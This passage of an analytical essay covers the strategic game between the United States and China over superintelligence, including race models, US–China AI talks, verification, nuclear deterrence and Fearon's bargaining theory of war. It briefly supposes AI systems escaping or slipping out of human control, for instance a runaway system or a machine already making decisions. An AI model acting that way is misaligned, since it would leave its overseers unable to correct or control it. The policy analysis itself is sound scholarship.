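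One finding is that countries tend to accelerate AI development when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk exceeds the advantage, cooperation becomes more stable, but countries may still accelerate.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose being first is worth 10 more than being second, and accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent against a slow rival and from 20 to 50 percent against a fast one. Either way, accelerating adds 3 to its expected benefit. Let *D* be the harm each country can expect if the winner has accelerated. Against a slow rival, accelerating raises the chance of this harm from zero to 80 percent, so it is worthwhile only if *D* is below 3.75. Against a fast rival, accelerating raises the chance only from 80 to 100 percent, so it is worthwhile as long as *D* is below 15.

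If *D* is below 3.75, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 3.75 and 15 it is a stag hunt, and above 15 restraint is best whatever the rival does. In the stag hunt, both countries would prefer to go slowly, but once one of them is racing, most of the danger already exists and the other adds little by joining. A shared fear of disaster that would have prevented a race can therefore fail to stop one that has begun.

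Countries in the model cannot stop AGI from arriving and can only make it safer or more dangerous. Coming second is also tolerable in the model, whereas Katzke and Futerman argue that it puts a state at its rival's mercy. The model therefore describes the present competition between companies and countries better than it describes a race for world domination. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until countries use common knowledge of the risks to coordinate. Common knowledge is hard to achieve, because each side must know the risks, know that the other knows them, and so on.

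*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Its model begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other instead. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes competition worse at each step. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems.

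It is surprising that repetition makes things worse, because it usually helps. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state that races once gains 1 point but may lose 3 points in every later round if its rival stops cooperating. If the chance of another round is at least 25 percent, the threat of this loss can stop both states from racing. But the threat works only if the rival can still punish. A state that gained a decisive strategic advantage in the first round could keep its 5 points for good. This may be why lessons from ordinary arms control, where a cheater usually gains little before its rival responds, apply poorly to superintelligence.

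*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful, using a formal model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. These models differ less in their logic than in their assumptions, above all about how likely and how harmful loss of control would be, which no model can determine.

### What Washington and Beijing have done

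Governments have acknowledged the danger for several years. In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of serious and even catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI. Later that month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their governments did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

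The talks resumed under Donald Trump. On 20 September 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua carried by China Daily, calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent said they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line" for AI accidents. He wanted the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, and he mentioned uncontrollable agents and non-state actors. These two dangers should, in theory, unite the major powers.

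Trump and Xi confirmed the plan in Washington a few days later. The White House announced that the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Straits Times reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. One purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

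An alert channel limits no research and reveals no secrets unless a government chooses to use it, so even rivals that intend to keep racing can agree to one. It could be valuable, for instance, if one country mistook the other's runaway system for a deliberate attack. But a week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

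Governments also tend to hide embarrassing accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union admitted it only two days later, after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Later that year, states agreed on a convention that requires early warning of nuclear accidents. An escaped AI system might leave no trace that a neighbour could measure, so a channel for reporting AI accidents would depend more on the honesty of the country responsible.

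Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange due that month.

The most concrete result was the agreement on human involvement in military decisions, but the evidence for it is Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. In the same interview, Bessent first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" and later said only that no *major* operation should begin without a human. The narrower version would leave each military free to let AI act alone in smaller operations. Without a text, it is unclear which version the presidents meant, or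 whether Xi would describe the agreement in the same way.

American leaders, by contrast, talk about winning. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues record. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", though according to VOA he also said of the technology that "we have to be careful". When Bessent discussed the Hugging Face attack in September, he said AI companies could slow down whenever they wanted to, treating this as a matter for the companies rather than something for governments to negotiate.

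Chinese statements put more weight on control. Xi did so in Shenzhen. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk framework that covers loss of control and sets red lines for dangerous abilities. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat America to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who says the story that China is racing comes almost entirely from people connected with the United States.

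This evidence has limits. A country that is behind has an interest in telling the leader to slow down, and a secret programme would not appear in public statements. An Atlantic Council analyst told VOA that China's army has also sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. American policy is inconsistent too. Washington has at times loosened its limits on chip sales to China, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two countries are in a race for survival.

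We cannot tell from the talks whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because in either game they would make friendly statements and keep competing. A better test is how one side reacts when the other seems to hold back. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, the United States is competing hard against a rival that is not racing to superintelligence. Either it doubts that China is holding back, which better verification might fix, or it wants the lead for its own sake, which verification would not change. Bessent's insistence on an American lead suggests that the second explanation is at least partly true.

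### Checking a promise about AI

If distrust is the problem, states do not need perfect verification to overcome it. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing is only 30 percent likely to be restraining itself, and carries out an inspection with a 60 percent chance of uncovering a secret programme. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability that Beijing is restraining itself rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 52 percent, which is just enough for restraint in the stag hunt above. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that the worse a race would be for both sides, the less certainty each needs.

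However, inspections can make a state more vulnerable. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the monitoring it needs can reveal too much. Inspectors must see enough to know that a state is keeping its promise, but they may also learn where its weapons are and how to defeat them. A state may prefer an expensive arms race to that risk.

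In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which Katzke and Futerman summarise, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this problem is worse for some technologies than for others. It depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's economy and armed forces. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look exposes many unrelated secrets when the technology is deeply integrated. Limits work best on things that are easy to distinguish and kept apart from everything else. Missile silos, for example, have no civilian use, and satellites can count them without anyone entering the country.

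Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart because the same model can write software for a bank and for a missile, and the same chips can run both. To learn what a model was for, inspectors might have to examine the model itself, its training data and its users, all of which companies and armies want to keep secret. AI is also spreading through offices, factories and headquarters, so there is no single place to inspect.

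Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but think superintelligence is an exception. Today, a project to build it would need the largest data centres, which are hard to hide from satellites because of their size and power use. No economy would depend on superintelligence before it was built. States could also keep the chips that train new models separate from those that run military systems, so that inspectors would see less of the military systems. Whistleblowers, independent auditors and devices built into the chips could provide further evidence.

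This is plausible for a separate government project, like the one that built the atomic bomb, but less convincing for the way companies develop AI now. Superintelligence might come from the next version of a commercial model, trained in a data centre that also serves millions of customers. Satellite images can show the building but not how capable the model trained inside will be. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Visible data centres may therefore make a limit fairly easy to check for some years, but probably not permanently.

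Vaynman and Volpe have also proposed a cartel of states and firms. A cartel is a group of suppliers that agree to limit what they sell, as oil producers do to keep prices high. Its members need not be friends or care about anyone else's safety, since each benefits from excluding outsiders. Including companies makes sense in AI because they know more than governments do about what their systems can do, and because only a few firms make the most advanced chips and models. Such a group could keep the most dangerous systems away from terrorists and new competitors.

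A cartel might work well against terrorism, where the United States and China want the same thing, but it would be much harder to use against a race between them. Members of oil cartels often cheat by pumping more than they promised, and their partners can respond by doing the same. But an AI company or government that cheated successfully might leave its partners no time to respond. Washington would also have to invite Chinese companies into a cartel that controls advanced AI, even though its chip rules are meant to keep those companies behind.

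## The shared interest in avoiding nuclear war

A government that lost the race to superintelligence would still have its nuclear weapons. If those weapons could deter the winner from attacking, coming second would be much less frightening, and a rival that secretly broke an AI agreement would gain much less. The fear of nuclear war also has a better record of keeping the peace than trade does. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for four decades and armed opposite sides in many conflicts, but never went to war with each other.

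### Destroying a country without defeating it

For most of history, an army had to defeat the enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued in 1966 that nuclear weapons had removed this requirement. Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, agrees that this change, more than the size of the explosions, was the real nuclear revolution.

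Nuclear weapons help the weaker side most. A country that would lose a war can still destroy the winner's cities if it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. No country, however rich or well armed, can safely conquer it. As early as 1946, the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the military had so far existed mainly to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them" (quoted in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*).

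Suppose a government values conquering a rival at 10 and losing several of its own cities at minus 1,000. Attacking makes sense only if the chance of nuclear retaliation is below about 1 percent. The defender can therefore deter an attack even if it is not sure that it could retaliate, because the attacker would have to be almost certain of avoiding retaliation.

Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, about 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's, and a tiny economy compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Fearon argues that North Korea's nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not even enabled it to stop the Kim family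 from building nuclear weapons.

North Korea is weaker evidence that nuclear weapons deter invasion than it seems, because nobody had invaded it in the half-century before its first nuclear test in 2006 either. It already had a treaty with China and enough artillery near the border to devastate Seoul. The war in Ukraine may be better evidence. In 2022 the NATO countries were far richer than Russia and had stronger conventional forces, yet they refused to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine because they feared a war with a nuclear power.

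If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons also make it safer to grow more slowly than a rival. In the earlier example about abundance, a state with 30 units of wealth had to trust a rival that had reached 700. It would need much less trust if it spent part of its wealth on nuclear forces that the rival could not destroy. But Japan, Taiwan and most other places have no nuclear weapons, so they would have to rely on a nuclear power's willingness to risk nuclear war for them.

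### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or provide a perfect defence against its weapons. To disarm a country such as Russia, an attacker would have to destroy submarines at sea, missile launchers on trucks, bombers that may be hidden or in the air, and weapons in deep bunkers, all at nearly the same time. If the rival has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is about 37 percent (0.99^100). To raise that to 95 percent, the attacker would need about a 99.95 percent chance against each weapon.

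In a real attack, the outcomes against different weapons would be linked. An attacker that misjudged how quietly a new submarine runs might miss several submarines at once, and one piece of malware might disable many weapons together. If the chance of destroying each weapon is still 99 percent, such links raise the chance of complete success above 37 percent, but they also mean that more weapons survive, on average, when the attack fails.

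The attacker would also not know the true probabilities. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real enemy, whereas engineers can correct an air traffic system over years of use. Suppose a government estimates from simulations that an attack has a 95 percent chance of success, but the simulations have a one-in-five chance of containing a mistake that would ruin the attack. The chance of success is then 76 percent, far too low for a government that can accept only a 1 percent risk of retaliation.

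The defender can make the attacker's task harder with decoys. Suppose it mixes 100 real launchers with 900 convincing fakes, and the attacker can destroy 950 of these 1,000 targets. The chance that all 50 survivors are fakes is less than 1 percent. The defender can also choose hiding places and routes by tossing coins. An AI couldn't predict the tosses without detailed physical information that it would have no way of getting.

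An attacker using a cyberattack might not need to find every weapon. Fearon accepts that a superintelligent system could try to disable a rival's communications or even its weapons. But the rival can restore its communications, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. The rival could guard against such an attack by separating its nuclear systems more strictly from other networks and giving its crews random codes on paper.

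Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the defender's sensors. A nuclear bomb also doesn't have to arrive by missile. Smugglers bring huge amounts of drugs into well-guarded countries, and a frightened state might smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could move some to Lake Baikal and the United States some to Lake Superior, beyond the reach of foreign navies.

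Fearon cites Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airfields, which used drones hidden deep inside Russia, to show that smuggling works. But the targets included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Smuggling can therefore help an attacker reach the other side's nuclear forces, as well as get a bomb past a missile defence.

Some of the countermeasures are dangerous too. If Americans found a foreign nuclear device in one of their ports during a crisis, they might take it for the start of an attack. Fearon acknowledges that an arms race to restore second-strike forces would bring new risks as well as costs. Horowitz (2026) adds that nuclear states with less confidence in their second strike seem more likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. A threat to the deterrent could therefore do harm even if the deterrent survived.

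### Geist and the limits of computation

Armies still hide from each other, despite advances in sensors and computers. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force, General Ronald Fogelman, predicted that by 2025 it would become possible to find and target anything that moves on the surface of the earth. *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), by the RAND researcher Edward Geist, argues that such predictions fail because of basic limits on what computers can do, rather than because the technology is immature. Herbert Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains Geist's two reasons.

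One reason is that data can be false. Sensors break, and enemies plant misleading evidence. Anyone who interprets the data needs a way to decide which reports to ignore. More data may not help with this, because the new data may be false too.

The other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires as it grows. Suppose sensors report 20 missile launchers, each of which may be real or a decoy. There are about a million possible combinations. With 40 reports there are about a trillion, and with 60 about a million trillion. Extra data can rule out some combinations, but the computer must compare each new report with what it already has. In the hardest problems, this work grows faster than computing power, so the answer may come too late, after the launchers have moved.

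This example exaggerates the difficulty, because good methods do not check every combination. Lin also points out that the theory concerns the worst case, which commanders may rarely face. Computers can often find a nearly optimal answer much faster than the best one. These are good replies for ordinary battles, in which finding 95 percent of the enemy's launchers is a very good result. They are less convincing for a disarming strike, because the remaining 5 percent could destroy several cities and because the defender has good reason to create the worst case deliberately.

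AI would help a defender hide its forces, because the defender knows those forces and can test its tricks against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to guess what the tricks will be. Geist therefore expects AI to be most useful to the side that is hiding. Another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), counts Geist's "fog-of-war machines", AI systems for deceiving an enemy, among the book's most inventive ideas.

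Geist's argument applies to countries that work hard to hide their weapons, but much less to a country with a few missiles in known places, which an enemy could easily target.

### The case for a decisive strategic advantage

Other writers think superintelligence would overcome these obstacles. Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who favours a large American lead, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, and vast numbers of mouse-sized drones could get close to nuclear forces and sabotage them. He admits that many frictions might slow this down, but he imagines a billion superintelligent scientists at work and expects armed forces without superintelligence to be hopelessly outclassed within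 years.

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, explains how an intelligence explosion could give one country this much military power. He is assessing the argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival developed superintelligence alone. With a large enough lead, a country could use its better AI to interfere with its rival's projects, expand its industry and design new weapons. Delaney stresses that the size of the lead matters, rather than the date a country crosses some threshold for superintelligence.

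The attacker might also not need to destroy every weapon. Govind Pimpale says in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that an attacker would have a decisive advantage if it could destroy *almost* all of its rivals' weapons and limit the damage from the rest to an acceptable level. Fearon mostly discusses a disarming strike and a perfect defence as separate ways out of the nuclear revolution, but an attacker could combine them by destroying most weapons on the ground and shooting down most of the others in flight. The table shows the effect for a rival with 100 weapons, again assuming independent chances.

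| Chance of destroying each weapon before launch | Chance of intercepting each survivor | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 37% |
| 99.95% | 0% | 95% |
| 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 99% | 95% | 95% |

Meeting the requirements in the last row would still be very hard, though easier than destroying 99.95 percent of the weapons before launch. This weakens the argument that each task is nearly impossible on its own. But a 95 percent chance of success leaves a 5 percent chance of losing at least one city, and interceptors would not stop a bomb already in a harbour.

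Much depends on how fast each side can build. Fearon points out that a brilliant design still needs factories, trained crews and thousands of practical decisions before it becomes a working weapon, which gives the rival time to respond. A paper published by OpenAI describes a scenario in which the rival might not have enough time. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, then before the last of America's twelve new Columbia-class submarines made its first patrol, the science would be decades ahead of what their designers had planned for. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and the sensors would still have to be built and deployed. But a country with automated factories might build them faster than its rival could replace its submarines.

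Many countermeasures, however, use old technology. A country does not need advanced AI to make decoys or move launchers at random. People have also predicted the end of mutual assured destruction before. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that two leading scholars announced it in 2006 and again 17 years later. China has greatly enlarged its nuclear arsenal since 2006, which is the kind of response Fearon would expect.

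Delaney takes a middle position. He thinks deterrence might survive even an early superintelligence, because an attack on a rival's arsenal could leave dozens of usable warheads. He also distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes victory almost certain, from an overwhelming one, which also keeps the winner's losses low. The United States might be able to defeat China but choose not to because it would risk losing some of its own cities.

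Delaney thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. China might expect this even if Fearon were right. That expectation affects another risk, that of an attack on the leading AI programme before it succeeds.

### Can anyone say what superintelligence could not do?

Humans may be in no position to judge whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues compare people who discuss the question to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A gorilla could list the dangers it knew, such as teeth and strength, but it would not think of guns. Humans may likewise overlook whatever method a superintelligence would use. Rendall and colleagues add that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses, for example, killed people before modern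 medicine, when people could hardly have conceived of them.

Fearon anticipates this objection and calls it "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. If we allow an AI any power that the laws of physics permit, no defence is good enough. If a country isolates its nuclear computers, someone can imagine an AI that brainwashes their operators, and if it smuggles bombs past a missile defence, someone can imagine an AI that detects all smuggling.

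Fearon replies that a threat without limits cannot guide policy. If AGI could do anything, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He prefers to start with what even a superintelligence could not do, such as travel faster than light or predict a coin toss without the necessary information.

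This is a good argument against using superintelligence as an excuse for whatever policy one already favours, but a weaker argument that deterrence will survive. The gorillas could not plan against guns, and that did not make guns less likely. A government can also assign some probability, say 5 percent, to methods it cannot describe, and spend more on protecting its nuclear forces as a result.

The gorilla comparison also leaves out a problem for the attacker. Suppose a superintelligence tells a president that it has found a way to disarm China. If the method is beyond human understanding, the president cannot check it, and nobody can test it in advance. The president would have to trust the machine and risk American cities. A government that doubted its control over the machine would have good reason to refuse. But a president's caution would not protect anyone if the machine were already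 making the decisions.

### A crisis as an auction

Even perfectly secure nuclear forces do not rule out war. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute may outbid a stronger rival.

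No sane government would choose a nuclear war over a lost dispute, but a government can bid in this way by doing things that make an accidental war more likely, such as sending warships close to the enemy's. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. It is believable because the government only has to accept some risk that events will escalate beyond its control, rather than decide to destroy itself.

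Suppose one government values winning a dispute at 10, another values it at 30, and both would count a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. The first will accept a risk of nuclear war of up to about 1 percent, and the second up to about 3 percent. If the risk rises slowly, the first government gives way at 1 percent and the crisis probably ends peacefully, but both have still run that 1 percent risk. Ten such crises would carry a combined risk of nearly 10 percent. Rendall and colleagues think it nearly certain that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run, and warn that its success so far has made people complacent.

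The Cuban missile crisis shows how such an auction can work. In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Some of President John F. Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb them, but he began with a naval blockade. The blockade could not remove the missiles already there, but it raised the chance of a clash at sea and left the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to decide how much of that risk to accept. After nearly a week, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

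During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had seven or eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, which had only a few dozen long-range missiles on its own soil. Yet American leaders were cautious because they could not be sure of destroying all the Soviet weapons. That supports Fearon's view that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter. The crisis is a poorer test of his claim that the side with more at stake has the advantage. The United States had an intense interest in nearby Cuba, but it also had more nuclear weapons and a stronger navy in the Caribbean, so we cannot tell which mattered most. Each side also got part of what it wanted, which is more like a negotiation than an auction.

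The two leaders did not control all the risks they were running. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. That day, American ships also dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to use the torpedo and another officer talked him out of it. American planners were also preparing an invasion of Cuba without knowing that Soviet troops there had short-range nuclear weapons.

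Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later recalled that the president had put the chance of war between one in three and even. A government would knowingly accept a one-in-three risk of nuclear war only if it valued winning the dispute at least half as much as avoiding the war. Kennedy is unlikely to have valued the removal of the missiles that highly. Either he overestimated the danger, or the crisis had become more dangerous than he would have chosen.

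Both leaders wanted to avoid nuclear war, which helped them settle the crisis but did not keep them out of it. AI could make a similar crisis worse without making a disarming strike possible. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear attack is unlikely even if a leader believes its prospects have improved. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Rendall and colleagues likewise argue that a government that wrongly believes a rival can find its submarines may feel it has to use its weapons before it loses them.

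### War below the nuclear threshold

Nuclear powers can also fight each other without using nuclear weapons. If each is confident that the other will not start a nuclear war, both may feel free to take risks in a smaller one. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir a year later, in a war that probably killed at least a thousand soldiers. Indian forces took care not to cross the line that divides Kashmir, and neither side used nuclear weapons.

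Deterrence therefore prevents the conquest of a country more reliably than it prevents a war over outlying territory. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, even from a nuclear power, if the defender did not care enough to risk nuclear war over it. The United States and China might fight at sea or over an island without either trying to occupy the other. *Denial Without Disaster*, a series of studies RAND published in 2024, examines how to keep a war over Taiwan below the nuclear threshold, which presupposes that such a war is possible.

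It is unclear whether AI would make limited wars more tempting. Fearon guesses that it would help defenders more, because attackers have to cross open ground where accurate weapons can hit them. He also expects cyberattacks to make commanders less confident that their own systems will work, which could discourage them from starting anything complicated. But this applies only if both sides are about equally capable. A state that could disable its enemy's communications while protecting its own might expect a quick victory with few losses.

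Such a victory might also be hard to keep limited. A nuclear power losing a conventional war can still raise the risk of nuclear war, or use one or two nuclear weapons to show that it is serious. AI that gave one side a great conventional advantage could bring the other to that choice sooner. The winning side might also threaten the enemy's deterrent by accident, because some radars and communication links serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attack meant to blind the enemy's ships could look like the start of a disarming strike. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows beyond what either side intended.

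## How states with common interests can still go to war

If the United States and China fought over an island and one of them ended up controlling it, both would have been better off agreeing to that outcome beforehand, because they would have kept the ships, soldiers and trade that the war destroyed. The same is true of almost any war, because both sides suffer losses whoever wins. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, written three decades before his chapter on AGI, Fearon (1995) asks what stops rational governments from reaching such a settlement before they fight. His answer helps test the premise that states with common interests do not go to war.

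### The settlements both sides prefer to war

Suppose states A and B both want a territory worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A has a 60 percent chance of winning, and each side loses 15 from fighting, whoever wins. On average, fighting is then worth 60 − 15 = 45 to A and 40 − 15 = 25 to B. B will therefore give up as much as 75 to avoid a war, so both sides prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 45 and 75. These splits are called the bargaining range.

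If A wins with probability *p*, and war costs A and B the fractions *a* and *b* of the prize, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. Its width is the total cost of the war, 30 in this example, whatever the odds. A weak state can expect a worse deal than a strong one, but there is always some deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon needs only three assumptions to show this: there is a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently; neither government likes to gamble with its territory and power; and the two sides can divide the prize.

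The room for a deal depends on how large the costs of war are relative to the prize. If the prize were worth 1,000 and war still cost each side 15, the range of deals both sides prefer to war would run from 585 to 615, only 3 percent of what is at stake. If instead the prize were worth 100 and a nuclear war would cost each side 200, both would prefer any split to war, even one that gave them nothing. Both would then have a strong reason to keep the peace, but they would still have to settle who gets what, so in a nuclear crisis each side can still keep raising the risk of war to make the other give in.

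When two states share an interest in avoiding war, there is always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting, but they may not find it or may not trust each other to keep it. Fearon thinks nearly all wars between rational states come from one of these two problems.

### When both sides expect to win

Suppose A thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, while B puts A's chance at 40 percent. A will demand at least 80 − 15 = 65. B thinks its own chance is 60 percent, so fighting is worth 60 − 15 = 45 to it, and it will concede at most 55. No split satisfies both. This happens whenever A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than the total cost of the war, which is 30 points here.

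If two governments had the same information and reasoned perfectly, they would reach the same estimate of their chances in a war. If their estimates differ, at least one has reasoned badly or they have different information. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better spies, and it knew how much its army had improved. Russia saw no need to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria, so Japan attacked, and it won the war.

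States want to avoid war, but they also want a good deal, which gives them a reason to exaggerate their strength or hide it. Japan could not have avoided war with Russia in 1904 by telling the Russians how strong it was. They had no reason to believe a claim that any weak state would also make, and Japan would have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it. In July 1914, Russia warned that it would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have given the same warning if it had been bluffing.

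AI may give governments more to hide from each other, since their most capable systems need not be public. But a government can also misjudge how willing its rival is to fight, even when both agree on each side's chance of winning. Suppose A again has a 60 percent chance of winning but does not know whether war would cost B 15 or only 5. B will concede 75 in the first case and 65 in the second. If A demands 65, it gets 65 for certain. If it demands 75 and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B's cost is low, it can expect 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 45 = 69, where 45 is A's expected payoff from war. A therefore makes the larger demand and accepts a 20 percent risk of war.

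B can't remove this risk by announcing that it is ready to fight, because it would say so even if it weren't. Mobilising its army is more convincing, since a state that didn't want to fight might not dare to do it, but it also makes war more likely. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions make war possible but are not enough to cause it, so explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If that is right, nobody can predict which crisis between Washington and Beijing would lead to war, though we can still ask what would raise the odds.

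Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubts that better information about each other is enough for states to avoid war. In the 1930s, Britain did not know how much Hitler wanted, and it made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As it learned more about his aims, it became more willing to fight. Many civil wars also continue for years after each side has learned what the other can do.

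### When one side is about to become stronger

Two states that know everything about each other may still fight if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose states A and B both want a prize, and controlling it is worth 100 now and 500 in the future. B has a 50 percent chance of winning a war now, but only a 10 percent chance later, because A is growing stronger. The winner of a war now would control the prize permanently, and fighting would reduce B's payoff by 10. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × (100 + 500) − 10 = 290 to B.

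If B waits, A can give it at most the whole 100 today. Later, B could get only 0.1 × 500 − 10 = 40 by fighting, so A need not offer it more than 40. Waiting is therefore worth at most 140 to B, less than half of what it can expect from war now. B's best choice is a preventive attack, which a state makes because it expects its rival to be stronger later.

Both would prefer a deal. If B took today's 100 and 200 of the future 500, each side would end up with 300, more than either could expect from fighting now, assuming that A would also lose 10 in the war. But B knows in advance that once A is strong, it can keep 460 of the 500, and nobody can make it hand over the 200 it promised. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able to break it and will want to.

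Greater losses from fighting today, with everything else unchanged, can deter B. If B would lose *c*, war is worth 300 − *c* to B, and B waits once *c* exceeds 160. A's losses do not affect B's decision, so a war that would ruin A, the rising state, but do little harm to B, the declining one, would not deter B.

The table shows what else could change B's mind. In the last row, a victory today has only a one-in-four chance of lasting. If it doesn't last, A recovers and B ends up with 40 in the future, the same as if it had waited.

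| Situation | Value to B of fighting now | Most B can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 290 | 140 |
| War now costs B 200 | 100 | 140 |
| Slower change: present worth 300, future worth 300 | 290 | 320 |
| Victory has a 25% chance of lasting | about 118 | 140 |

A slow shift in power is safer because the rising state can offer its rival more before the rival becomes weak. A state that is catching up over several decades can make concessions along the way in return for peace, but one that will be far ahead in two years has little time to do so. Some people expect advanced AI to cause such a large, fast shift.

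Powell's general condition is that war follows when the rising state's power, meaning what it could secure by fighting, will grow by more than peace would save. In the original example, A could secure 290 by fighting now and 0.9 × 500 − 10 = 440 by fighting later, an increase of 150. Peace would save only the 20 that the two states together would lose in a war now. Since 150 is far more than 20, any promise that B could believe would be too small to prevent war.

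The threshold depends on who makes the offers. The calculation above follows Fearon in letting A make them, which leaves B with only 40 of the future. In Powell's model of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers, so B could offer A the 440 that A could win by fighting and keep 60. Waiting would then be worth 160 to B, and B would wait once the cost of war exceeded 140.

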